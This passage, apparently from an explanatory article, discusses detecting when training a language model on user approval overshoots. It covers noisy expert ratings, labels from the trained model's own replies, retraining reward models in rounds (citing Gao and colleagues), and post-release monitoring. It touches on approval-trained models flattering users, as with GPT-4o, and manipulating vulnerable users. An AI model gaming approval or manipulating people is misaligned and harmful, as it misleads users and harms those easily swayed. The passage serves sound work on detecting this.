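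Expert ratings are noisy, so the rule won't find the exact peak. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of 0.05. In the example above, that is too imprecise to tell whether expert ratings are higher at an approval of 1.0 or 1.6, but easily precise enough to detect their fall by the time approval reaches 3.5. Picking the best of many versions also slightly overstates the winner's rating, so the final figure should come from a sample not used to choose it.

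The rated replies have to be the trained model's own. The correlation of 0.55 held for replies written before training, but among replies with an approval of around 2.5, higher approval goes with lower value. We can't detect that from old labels if they cover hardly any such replies.

Fresh labels can also be used to train a new reward model, which is then used for further training. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. This assumes that every round works as well as the first, which they expect to fail if the rounds become too short. The source of the labels matters even more. In the example, another round of users' clicks would only measure $S$ again, with the same preference for validation, so the new labels have to come from someone who can judge at least part of $T$.

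After release, developers should keep running the same checks on real conversations, since users push back and leave things out in ways that test messages don't capture. They can't use A/B tests that measure approval to check a model trained on approval, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Random samples are also poor at finding harm to a small group. If 2 per cent of users are easily manipulated, a sample of 200 conversations will include about four of them, so reviewers should seek out long conversations, repeated pushback and signs of crisis. Developers can also ask a smaller group of consenting users to rate the advice again after acting on it.
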